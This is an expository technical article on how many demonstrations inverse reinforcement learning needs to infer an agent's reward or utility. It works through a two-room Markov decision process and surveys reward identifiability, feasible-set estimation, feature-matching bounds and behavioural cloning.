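# How many demonstrations it takes to learn an agent's utility in a Markov decision process

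## What is being estimated, and from what data

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent values, expressed as a reward, from a record of what it does. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could infer the coefficients of a cost function from an optimal controller, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to recover utility functions from observations.

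A psychologist may want the reward as a model of how a person or an animal learns, while an engineer may want to give it to a machine that should do the same job. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes both motives from the 2000 paper that set out the problem. It also repeats that paper's remark that a reward is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a full list of what the agent does in each situation. The number of demonstrations needed to infer the reward depends on the purpose, and a problem with two states is enough to show why.

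### A house with two rooms

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of S states, A actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a rule for how much future rewards count. That rule is either a horizon of H steps, after which the process ends, or a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay.

For example, suppose an agent lives in a house with a cold room and a warm room, so there are S = 2 states. At each step it can stay where it is or try the door, so there are A = 2 actions. Trying the door moves it to the other room with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves it in the same room. A step that begins in the warm room has reward 1, a step that begins in the cold room has reward 0, and the discount factor is γ = 0.8.

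A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A trajectory is one recorded run of states and actions, such as cold, door, cold, door, warm, stay, warm, stay, …. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, here 0 + 0 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 3.2. The value of a policy in a state, V(s), is the average return over the trajectories the policy could produce from that state. Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

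Consider the policy "try the door when cold, stay when warm". From the warm room it earns 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. From the cold room its value has to satisfy

V(cold) = 0 + 0.8 × (¾ × 5 + ¼ × V(cold)),

which gives V(cold) = 3.75. Now let the agent deviate for one step. If it sits still in the cold room once and then resumes, it gets 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. If it tries the door in the warm room once, it gets 1 + 0.8 × (¾ × 3.75 + ¼ × 5) = 4.25. Either deviation loses 0.75. A policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step deviation gains anything, so this one is optimal, and it has a margin β of 0.75 over the alternatives.

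### The inverse problem, and two meanings of utility

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the usual problem. They sought a reward under which an agent's observed behaviour is optimal, given that behaviour, the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. The observed agent is the demonstrator, called the expert in most papers. Two of the paper's three methods use the demonstrator's complete policy. The third uses only a finite set of observed trajectories, so the question of sample size arises only for that method.

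The word "utility" covers two objects in this literature. Often it is just the reward, meaning what the agent gets out of a step in the warm room. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the word for an increasing function U that the agent applies to the total reward of a whole trajectory. An agent with U(G) = √G turns down a fair coin toss between 0 and 9 in favour of a certain 4, because half of √9 is 1.5 and √4 is 2, although the toss is worth 4.5 on average. The reward then describes the task and the curvature of U describes the attitude to risk. One can try to learn the reward given U, or U given the reward, or both together. When U is a straight line only the average return matters, and the unknown is the reward alone. (There is a third usage to watch for: Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*,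 call a policy's expected return its utility.)

### Why more data does not settle the reward

Suppose the observer has watched the agent in the two-room house long enough to know its policy with certainty. Which rewards would explain that policy?

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. If every step gives a reward of 1 in either room, every policy has a value of 5 from either room. Multiplying the original reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, multiplying it by 10 multiplies all values by 10, and adding 2 to every reward raises all values by 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10.

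Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′, where Φ(s), the potential of state s, can be any number. The first step of a trajectory contributes −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂). The terms cancel in pairs along the trajectory, leaving only −Φ(s₀), so the value of every policy from s₀ shifts by the same amount whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy and that any other kind of bonus, apart from positive rescaling, may fail to preserve it unless one assumes more about the MDP. Klassen (2016), in course slides on that paper also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example of such a bonus. Two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding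 away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

In the two-room house, set Φ(cold) = 0 and Φ(warm) = 10. Averaged over whether the door opens, the rewards become:

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, try the door | 0 | 6 |
| Warm, stay | 1 | −1 |
| Warm, try the door | 1 | −7 |

The agent in the right-hand column still does best by going to the warm room and staying there, and a one-step deviation still loses it 0.75 in either room. This is so even though its rewards, −1 for each step in the warm room and 0 for staying in the cold one, seem to suggest the opposite taste.

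Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that when two rewards induce the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. How much ambiguity remains depends on the demonstrator. A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best, while one that errs at random, and less often when the mistake would be worse, also reveals something about how much better those actions are. Even then, the reward is determined only up to shaping, as Cao and colleagues' count shows. The reward table for the house has four entries, and a randomising demonstrator supplies two independent frequencies, one per room. That leaves two free numbers, one per state, which make up a potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit as a theorem that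 holds however rich the data, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

Real recordings can leave even more open. If every run starts in the warm room, the demonstrator never leaves it, so the recordings don't show what it would do in the cold room. The cold room's reward could then be any number up to 1 without making it worthwhile to go through the door. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the reward in states an optimal demonstrator never visits can take any value that doesn't make going there worthwhile.

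So far we have considered only one environment. In a second house, where the door is nailed shut, an agent in the cold room with the original reward has no reason to prefer the handle to sitting still. An agent with the right-hand column as its reward would keep trying the handle forever, because each try earns it 6. Watching the demonstrator in this second house could therefore separate the two rewards. Cao and colleagues show that for randomising demonstrators, two environments determine the reward up to an added constant, provided their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough in the right way. They also warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose the environments so that few demonstrations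 suffice.

### Four targets

No number of demonstrations in a single environment is enough to learn the reward, so the question of how many it takes needs a different target, one that can be learned from data. The literature has settled on roughly four such targets.

A modest goal is to find a policy that earns at most ε less than the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward but still outputs a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator's under that unknown reward. Ambiguity about the reward is often harmless for this goal, but not always. A learner that optimises either column of the table above ends up in the warm room, while one that settles on the constant reward may end up anywhere.

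The learner can try to recover every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, instead of choosing one. These rewards form the feasible set, which has an explicit formula. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error of an estimated set by the Hausdorff distance. The estimate is within ε if, for each reward in either set, the other set contains a reward that differs from it by at most ε in every state, action and step. This standard is demanding and slightly odd to act on, because every feasible set includes the constant reward, and someone who knows the set perfectly still has to pick a member. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee bears on the usual rules for picking one.

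Another approach is to test how well a candidate reward fits the demonstrator's behavior. The compatibility gap is the best value any policy could achieve under the candidate minus the value the demonstrator achieves under it. For example, suppose the candidate is "1 per step in the cold room, 0 in the warm room" and the agent starts in the cold. The best policy stays there and earns 5. The demonstrator keeps trying the door and earns only 1.25 before it gets out, so the gap is 3.75. The gap is zero for both the original reward and the shaped one. In the framework Lazzati and colleagues introduced, the learner estimates the gap and accepts or rejects the candidate accordingly. A reward is feasible exactly when its gap is zero, and a reward that nearly fits has a small gap. The gap depends on units (halving the reward halves the gap), so a threshold is only meaningful if the rewards share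 a scale. Lazzati and colleagues keep them all between −1 and 1.

The remaining target is a statistical estimate of the reward itself, under an assumed formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities. The formula is usually softmax, which makes better actions more likely but gives every action some probability. Rewards that differ only by shaping produce the same choice probabilities, so the learner has to estimate one agreed representative of them. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy and then reconstructs a particular reward from it by least squares. This gives a definite number for each state and action, but its accuracy depends on the assumed formula.

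The meaning of ε in a guarantee therefore depends on the target. It may be an amount of return, reward per step, or an error in a gap. One kind of error can sometimes be converted into another, but it can grow in the process. Metelli and colleagues show that an error of ε in the reward can become an error proportional to H × ε in value, since it can recur at each of the H steps of the horizon.

### What counts as a sample

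The most familiar unit of data is the demonstrated trajectory, and the observer has n of them. Each trajectory contains many observed choices, where a choice is a state together with the action the demonstrator took in it. In the two-room house, treating a hundred runs of a hundred steps as ten thousand data points is badly misleading. A demonstrator that starts in the cold room needs on average 4/3 tries to get through the door and never comes back, so only about 133 of the ten thousand choices come from the cold room. The rest all record the demonstrator staying in the warm room.

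If the learner can query the demonstrator ("what would you do in the cold room?"), 133 queries give the same information about that room. Asking these questions is easy when the demonstrator is a program but tedious when the demonstrator is a surgeon.

An environment sample is one observed transition, which the learner uses to find out how the environment behaves. The number of environment samples, m, is separate from n. With simulator access, also called a generative model, the learner picks any state and action and receives a random next state. Without it, the learner must start where the environment starts and find its own way to the states it wants to study, as in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where neither the dynamics nor the demonstrator's policy is known beforehand. Some papers combine the two counts. In the protocol of Metelli and colleagues, one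 request returns both a next state and a demonstrator's action, so a sample count from their paper is not a number of trajectories.

A problem can also need much more of one kind of data than the other. If the observer knows that the demonstrator in the house never randomises, seeing it act once in each room reveals the whole policy. Learning that the door works three times in four takes far more observations.

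### Accuracy, confidence and the square root of n

Because the data are random, no method can ensure a small error every time. A method can only guarantee that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the largest error we will tolerate, and δ is the largest probability we will accept that an unrepresentative sample leads to a bigger error.

The standard tool for connecting these to n is Hoeffding's inequality. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random numbers between 0 and b, all with mean μ. Then

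P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/b²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, take logarithms and solve for ε:

ε = b √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Because n is under the square root, halving the error takes four times the data. Increasing the confidence takes much less additional data, because δ enters only through a logarithm.

Suppose an observer wants to estimate the demonstrator's average return in the two-room house when it starts in the cold. Returns lie between 0 and 5, so b = 5. Runs of 30 steps are long enough, because all later steps together add less than 0.01. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives n = 25 × ln 40 / (2 × 0.25), which rounds up to 185 trajectories. For ε = 0.25, it gives 738. Keeping ε = 0.5 but making failure ten times rarer, with δ = 0.005, takes only 300. For the question about the door, 738 tries are also enough to estimate its success rate to within 0.05 with 95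 per cent confidence.

The inequality needs independent observations. Separate runs are independent of each other, but the steps within a run are not. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* has to handle this dependence because its demonstrations come from a Markov chain. The inequality also covers only one average at a time. To estimate k averages accurately at once, one can allow each a failure probability of δ/k, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). Many of the logarithms in published sample sizes come from this adjustment. This adjustment is not enough for the feasible set, because the guarantee has to hold for the least favourable reward in the set, so Metelli and colleagues use a stronger inequality.

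Published guarantees combine target, demonstrator and data in different ways:

| Target | Assumed demonstrator | Data access | Unit of sample count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that earns as much as the demonstrator (Abbeel and Ng) | Maximises an unknown reward | Recorded trajectories; dynamics known or simulated | Demonstrated trajectories, n |
| The whole feasible set (Metelli and colleagues) | Optimal | Simulator access, and queries to the demonstrator in any state | Requests, each returning a next state and a demonstrator's action |
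| The feasible set, with exploration (*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) | Optimal | The learner explores from the start state; dynamics and policy both unknown | Environment samples, m, from the learner's own runs |
| Compatibility of a given candidate (Lazzati and colleagues) | Optimal, or suboptimal by an amount within known limits | Recorded trajectories, plus either exploration or a fixed batch of data | Trajectories, n, and environment samples, m, counted separately |
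| A parameter of a behaviour model, up to shaping (*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*) | Softmax | Recorded behaviour from a Markov chain | Single observed choices |

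## Matching the demonstrator's average return

The oldest bound on the number of demonstrations is for the most modest target, a policy that earns almost as much as the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng obtained it by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s).

In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might record whether it is in the middle lane. The observer can compute every feature but doesn't know the weights. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

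Let μᵢ(π) be the average discounted total of feature i under policy π. The value of π is then w₁μ₁(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π). In the two-room house with the single feature "warm", a demonstrator that starts in the cold has μ = 3.75. A policy with the same k averages as the demonstrator has the same average return, whatever the weights are. The learner therefore estimates k numbers from the demonstrations, however many states there are.

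Abbeel and Ng's learner needs the transition probabilities to find such a policy. It starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until no weights give a margin above the tolerance. Finally, it mixes the collected policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the mixture's averages come close to the demonstrator's. None of these steps requires further demonstrations.

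### From k averages to a number of trajectories

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality in three steps. A discounted total of numbers between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ brings it back to between 0 and 1. If μ̂ᵢ is the average of feature i over n demonstrated trajectories, then

P((1 − γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n).

All k estimates have to be good at once, so the k failure probabilities add up to at most 2k exp(−2τ²n).

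It remains to convert feature errors into an error in value. Abbeel and Ng allow each μ̂ᵢ an error of ε/(2√k), which means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). The vector of k errors then has a Euclidean length of at most √k × ε/(2√k) = ε/2. The search for a policy may add another ε/2. Since the weight vector has length at most 1, the error in value is at most ε. Setting 2k exp(−2τ²n) equal to δ and solving for n gives the theorem:

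n ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

If there are k = 10 features and γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then ε(1 − γ) is 0.01, the fraction is 200,000 and the logarithm is ln 400 ≈ 5.99, so n is about 1.2 million trajectories.

Most of that number comes from the accuracy required. Feature totals range up to 10, so an error of 0.1 is one per cent of the range, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 runs to estimate even one such average that closely. Splitting the error between estimation and search multiplies this by 4, the conversion through Euclidean length multiplies it by k = 10, and requiring all ten estimates to succeed multiplies it by about 1.6. Allowing an error of 1, a tenth of the range, would reduce the requirement to 12,000 runs.

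Experiments have needed far fewer demonstrations than the theorem gives. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each, where 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. A few demonstrated trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator's performance, whereas the theorem gives about 100,000 for k = 64, even for an error of a tenth of the range. In a driving simulator, the method reproduced five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible, from one two-minute demonstration of each. However, Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection and judged the likeness by eye.

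Part of the gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the totals, not their variance. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound for feature matching whose leading term is proportional to √(V/n), where V is the variance of the feature totals across the demonstrator's runs. If the runs have similar totals, V is small and fewer runs are needed.

### Measuring the error feature by feature

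The factor k in the theorem comes from measuring the error by Euclidean length, and it is avoidable. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the error in value cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature. It is enough to estimate each μᵢ to within ε/2 instead of ε/(2√k). The demonstrator's own policy then lies within ε/2 of the estimates on every feature, so at least one such policy exists. Any policy that does so is within ε of the demonstrator on every feature, and hence in value. The requirement falls to

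n ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

which is 120,000 trajectories in the example. The number of features now enters only through the logarithm.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reached a bound of this form by treating the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, or a lottery over policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst next to the demonstrator. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, while features may now run from −1 to 1. The learner's best guaranteed lead is

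v* = max over policies π, min over weights w, of Σ wᵢ(μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(demonstrator)).

The value of the game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and an optimal policy for those weights does at least as well as the demonstrator. The algorithm plays the game over many rounds. In each round, it finds an optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator.

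The final mixture earns at least the demonstrator's return plus v* − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if n ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ). Here ε′ is at most ε/3, because the error has to cover the finite number of rounds as well. That division by 3 costs a factor of 9, so for k = 10 the theorem as stated is hardly better than the older one:

| Features k | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire, ε′ = ε/3 | Feature by feature, exact search |
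|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 1.08 million | 120,000 |
| 100 | 16.6 million | 1.49 million | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 1.91 million | 212,000 |

Syed and Schapire don't claim that their algorithm needs fewer demonstrations than Abbeel and Ng's. Citing a conversation with Abbeel, they say they believe the smaller number is enough for the older algorithm too. Their algorithm's gains are in computing time and in the lead v*, which is positive when some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. Getting this lead requires knowing in advance whether each feature is good or bad, for example that collisions are bad. In their driving simulator, a demonstrator that drove slowly and tried to hit things had 2.23 collisions a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's had no collisions.

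The learner could even work without demonstrations, and then it drove as fast as it could without risking a crash. An observer who doesn't know the signs of the feature weights has to enter each feature twice, once negated, and add a feature that is always zero. That turns 10 features into 21, raises the number of demonstrations to 1.21 million and forces v* to zero, so the learner goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

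### Good behaviour under a wrong reward

All these theorems are about the policy, and the two-room house shows how wrong the weights found along the way can be. Suppose the warm room is lit, the cold room is dark, and the two features are "warm" and "lit". The demonstrator likes warmth and mildly dislikes light, with weights 0.6 and −0.4. A step in the warm room is worth 0.2 to it and a step in the cold room is worth 0, so it goes from the cold room to the warm room and stays there. Its feature averages are (3.75, 3.75).

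Suppose the learner starts with the policy of staying in the cold, whose averages are (0, 0). The demonstrator's lead over this policy is largest when the two weights are equal, say ½ each. The best policy for those weights is to go to the warm room and stay there, which matches the demonstrator exactly. The algorithm then stops with no loss of return, but its reward has the wrong sign on light. Further runs would not correct the sign, because warmth and light always occur together.

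The mistake starts to lower the agent's return when someone turns the heating off and the rooms differ only in light. An agent that maximises the learned reward then leaves the dark room for the lit one. Under the demonstrator's true weights it earns −0.4 × 3.75 = −1.5, whereas it would have earned 0 by staying put.

Even with better-chosen features, the weights in these algorithms are poor estimates of anyone's preferences. In Abbeel and Ng's method, the weights point in the direction in which the learner still falls short, and in Syed and Schapire's, an opponent in a game chooses them. The algorithms also output a mixture of policies, each optimal for its own weights, so there may be no single reward to report. Abbeel and Ng did find that the weights in their driving experiment generally made sense, though they note that their theory does not guarantee this. The weight on collisions was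 negative for the careful driver and positive for the driver who aimed at other cars.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seek a guarantee on the reward itself. They take the demonstrator's policy as known, estimate the transition probabilities from samples, and look for a reward under which that policy is optimal in the true environment. The number of samples they require grows roughly as S² log(SA)/β², where β is the margin, so it grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero. This kind of guarantee is stronger than a bound on return because it rules out a reward that fits only the estimated environment. The weights ½ and ½ would still satisfy it, even though they did not produce the demonstrator's policy, because they explain that policy perfectly.

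### Copying the actions

A learner that only needs to behave like the demonstrator does not have to estimate rewards. Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the recorded choices, like any classifier, and needs no knowledge of the dynamics.

Behavioral cloning is thought to need many demonstrations because its mistakes can compound. Suppose each run lasts H steps and the total reward lies between 0 and R. A clone with a small probability of error at each step has H chances to err, and a single error can lead it to states that no demonstration covers, where it may lose up to R. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals H and the loss grows as H². Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2020 that learners with only recorded data cannot avoid this quadratic growth when the demonstrator may use an unrelated rule at each step.

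Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the result changes when the clone uses the same rule at every step, as in nearly all practical work. Their proof counts runs that contain any mistake, rather than individual mistakes. Here is a short version for a demonstrator that never randomises. Suppose a candidate policy would disagree with the demonstrator somewhere in a run with probability p. The probability that it matches all n demonstrated runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). If there are N candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate that matches all the runs has p ≤ ln(N/δ)/n. A clone earns exactly what the demonstrator earns in any run where they never disagree, so its expected loss is at most R × p.

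Foster and colleagues prove that the standard method, which picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest likelihood, has a loss of at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n. This bound depends on the horizon only through R. They also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game with runs of different lengths, and the loss, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length.

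With behavioral cloning, the error shrinks as 1/n, rather than the 1/√n of feature matching, because the learner needs to see a deterministic demonstrator act only once in each state. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as much data with cloning, compared with a hundred times as much with feature matching.

The drawback of cloning is that its bound grows with the number of candidate rules. With S states and A actions there are N = A^S deterministic rules, so ln N = S ln A. For R = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in the earlier example, and with four actions, the cloning formula gives 800 × (ln 40 + S ln 4) trajectories. That is 114,000 for 100 states, close to the 120,000 for matching ten features with an exact search, and the two are equal at about 105 states. On Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells, the cloning formula gives 18 million. The comparison is only a rough guide,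 because both formulas are upper bounds with generous constants.

A demonstrator that randomises takes away most of cloning's advantage. Foster and colleagues show that the loss then generally shrinks only as 1/√n, by an amount that depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its return. In the worst case the number of trajectories is again quadratic in H, even with a single rule for all steps. (With a softmax demonstrator and deterministic dynamics, the error in the distribution of trajectories can still shrink as 1/n.)

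### When a reward saves demonstrations

Estimating feature averages works better than copying the demonstrator's actions when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment. One copying method repeated the demonstrator's recorded action in cells where it had been observed and moved at random elsewhere. This method needed far more trajectories than theirs. Two other copying methods used one rule for each of the 64 regions. They learned faster at the start but never reached the demonstrator's level of performance, because rules of this kind can't represent the demonstrator's policy.

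*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for softmax demonstrators. With d features and deterministic dynamics, cloning and feature matching reproduce the distribution of the demonstrator's trajectories at the same rate, d/n. The choice between them then depends on whether a short list of features describes the reward or the policy. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in continuous control, the errors of a broad class of cloning methods can grow exponentially with the horizon. Feature matching avoids this growth as long as the true reward is in the assumed class, because it uses the dynamics to check where its policy leads.

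The saving is limited. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions where every method loses at least a constant times H/n, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the demonstrator at every step. The learner also has to know the dynamics or estimate them. Syed and Schapire sketch how to estimate them from the demonstrations alone, but the number of trajectories needed then grows as S³A/ε³, up to logarithms. Feature matching was attractive because the number it needed didn't depend on the number of states, and this approach loses that advantage.

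The guarantee also requires a weighted sum of the features to match the reward closely. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, if the best such sum differs from the reward by up to ε_R in each state, the mismatch uses up 2ε_R/(1 − γ) of the permitted error ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an ε_R of 0.005 uses up all of it, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that accuracy, however many demonstrations there are.

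## Recovering every reward that explains an optimal demonstrator

A learner that matches the demonstrator's return may still infer the wrong reward. If the goal is to learn about the reward itself, the learner can instead estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. If the demonstrator is optimal, this takes few observations of the demonstrator but a great many of the environment.

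### A formula for the feasible set

In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues gave a formula that generates every feasible reward in a discounted MDP, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapts it to a horizon of H steps. A reward is feasible exactly when there are numbers V and c such that, for every state, action and step h,

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Σ p(s′|s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) − cₕ(s, a),

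where the sum runs over the next states s′. The values V can be any numbers, except that they are 0 after the last step. The penalty c is zero for every action that the demonstrator sometimes takes in that state and step, and zero or more for every other action.

Vₕ(s) is the total reward an optimal agent expects to collect from state s at step h onwards. After taking action a, it expects to collect the average of Vₕ₊₁ over the next states. If the demonstrator takes a, the reward for a must equal the difference between these two values. If the demonstrator never takes a, the reward may be smaller, and c is then the loss from taking a once. The reward cannot be larger, because then the demonstrator would do better by taking a.

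In the two-room house, which has a discount factor, the formula is the same except that γ multiplies the sum. With V(warm) = 5 and V(cold) = 3.75, it gives back the original reward:

| State and action | Value now minus discounted value next | Penalty c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, try the door | 3.75 − 3.75 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, stay | 3.75 − 3 = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Warm, stay | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
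| Warm, try the door | 5 − 3.25 = 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Changing V(warm) to −5 and keeping the penalties produces the shaped reward from earlier. In general, changing V shapes the reward, and changing c alters how bad the avoided actions are. In the house example, we can choose two values and two penalties, so all four entries of the reward table can change. The demonstrator's policy only determines which entries carry a penalty.

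### How estimation errors change the set

The observer doesn't know the transition probabilities p or the demonstrator's policy, so it puts estimates of both into the formula and obtains R̂, an estimate of the true set R. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is large if a reward in R has nothing close to it in R̂, or if R̂ includes a reward that is far from every reward in R.

Metelli and colleagues keep all rewards between −1 and 1. The zero reward explains any behaviour, so it belongs to both sets, and no reward in this range is more than 1 away from it. The error, measured as the Hausdorff distance between the sets, therefore never exceeds 1.

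Their continuity theorem bounds the distance by

2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = max over s, a, h of (H − h + 1) × (mistake + Σ|p(s′|s, a) − p̂(s′|s, a)|).

The mistake term is 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the demonstrator ever takes action a in state s at step h, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total error in the next-state probabilities. The factor H − h + 1 is the number of steps left, which limits how large V and c can be.

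The proof takes a reward r from the true set and keeps its V and c, but replaces the true probabilities and actions in the formula with the estimated ones. The resulting reward r̃ is feasible for the estimated problem and differs from r by at most ρ. It may fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so Metelli and colleagues divide it by 1 + ρ, which does not affect which policies are optimal. The distance from r is then

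|r − r̃/(1 + ρ)| = |(r − r̃) + ρr|/(1 + ρ) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

The same argument works in the other direction.

Suppose H = 10, the observer knows exactly which actions the demonstrator takes, and the largest error in the transition probabilities is 0.01. In the two-room house, for example, estimating that the door works with probability 0.755 instead of 0.75 would give this error, because the probabilities that it works and that it fails are each off by 0.005. At the first step, ρ = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the sets differ by at most 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

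Now suppose the transition probabilities are exactly right, but the observer has missed one action that the demonstrator sometimes takes at the first step. Then ρ = 10 and the bound is 20/11, or about 1.82. The distance cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It still guarantees nothing if the missed action belongs to the last step, because then ρ = 1 and the bound is 1.

Metelli and colleagues give an example where the error is this large. Every action in a state leads to the same place, and the demonstrator alternates between two of the actions. Both must be optimal, so they must have the same reward. An observer who has seen only one of them would accept a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for the other. The nearest reward function that explains the demonstrator gives both actions 0, so the error is 1.

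### Seeing every action at least once

The mistake term depends on whether the demonstrator ever takes an action, but not on how often. An optimal agent only randomises between equally good actions. If it takes one action 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, both have the same Q-value, just as they would if it chose evenly between them, so the proportions carry no information about the reward.

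Because the demonstrator is optimal, seeing it take an action once is enough to show that the action is optimal. Showing that it never takes an action is harder, since the observer has to see the demonstrator in that state often enough that a rare action would probably have appeared. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability 0.05, the chance of not seeing it in n visits is 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 after 58 visits and 0.049 after 59, so the observer needs 59 visits to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing the action.

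That is for one state at one step. Two rooms and ten steps give 20 combinations of room and step. If each may have one such action, the observer can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/20. This takes 117 visits to each combination, or 2,340 queries in all. If the observer knows that the demonstrator never randomises, 20 queries are enough.

In general, the number of visits per state and step is about ln(1/δ)/π_min for small π_min, where π_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator takes any action. Metelli and colleagues must assume that the observer knows a positive π_min, because otherwise no number of visits could rule out an even rarer action. These counts also assume that the observer can ask about any state.

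The mistake term is also 1 for an error in the other direction. If a demonstrator who is supposed to be optimal takes a single suboptimal action, the observer counts that action as optimal.

### Sampling everything equally

Learning the transition probabilities takes far more data. With a simulator, the simplest method is to sample every combination of state, action and step equally often. Metelli and colleagues analyse this method and call it US-IRL (for uniform sampling). Each round samples one next state and one action from the demonstrator for every combination. The algorithm then uses the number of samples so far to compute an upper bound on the error of the estimated set, and stops when this bound falls below ε.

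In the house, with a horizon of 10 steps in place of the discount factor, a rough calculation shows that about 1.6 million samples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The bound 2ρ/(1 + ρ) is at most 2ρ, so ρ ≤ 0.05 is enough. The total error in the next-state probabilities must then be at most 0.005, which means an error of at most 0.0025 in the probability of changing rooms. The observer needs this accuracy for both actions in both rooms, and Hoeffding's inequality gives about 406,000 samples for each of these four room-action pairs.

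The general bound for US-IRL, when the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the demonstrator's policy is known, is

m ≤ (8H²SA/ε²) × (ln(SA/δ) + (S − 1)C),

where C is a further logarithm, about 15 in this example. For the house it gives about 6 million requests. This is more than the 1.6 million from Hoeffding's inequality partly because US-IRL checks its stopping rule after every round, so its error limit has to hold at all sample sizes at once. If the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, the observer cannot pool samples across steps. H² becomes H³, and the house takes about 70 million requests.

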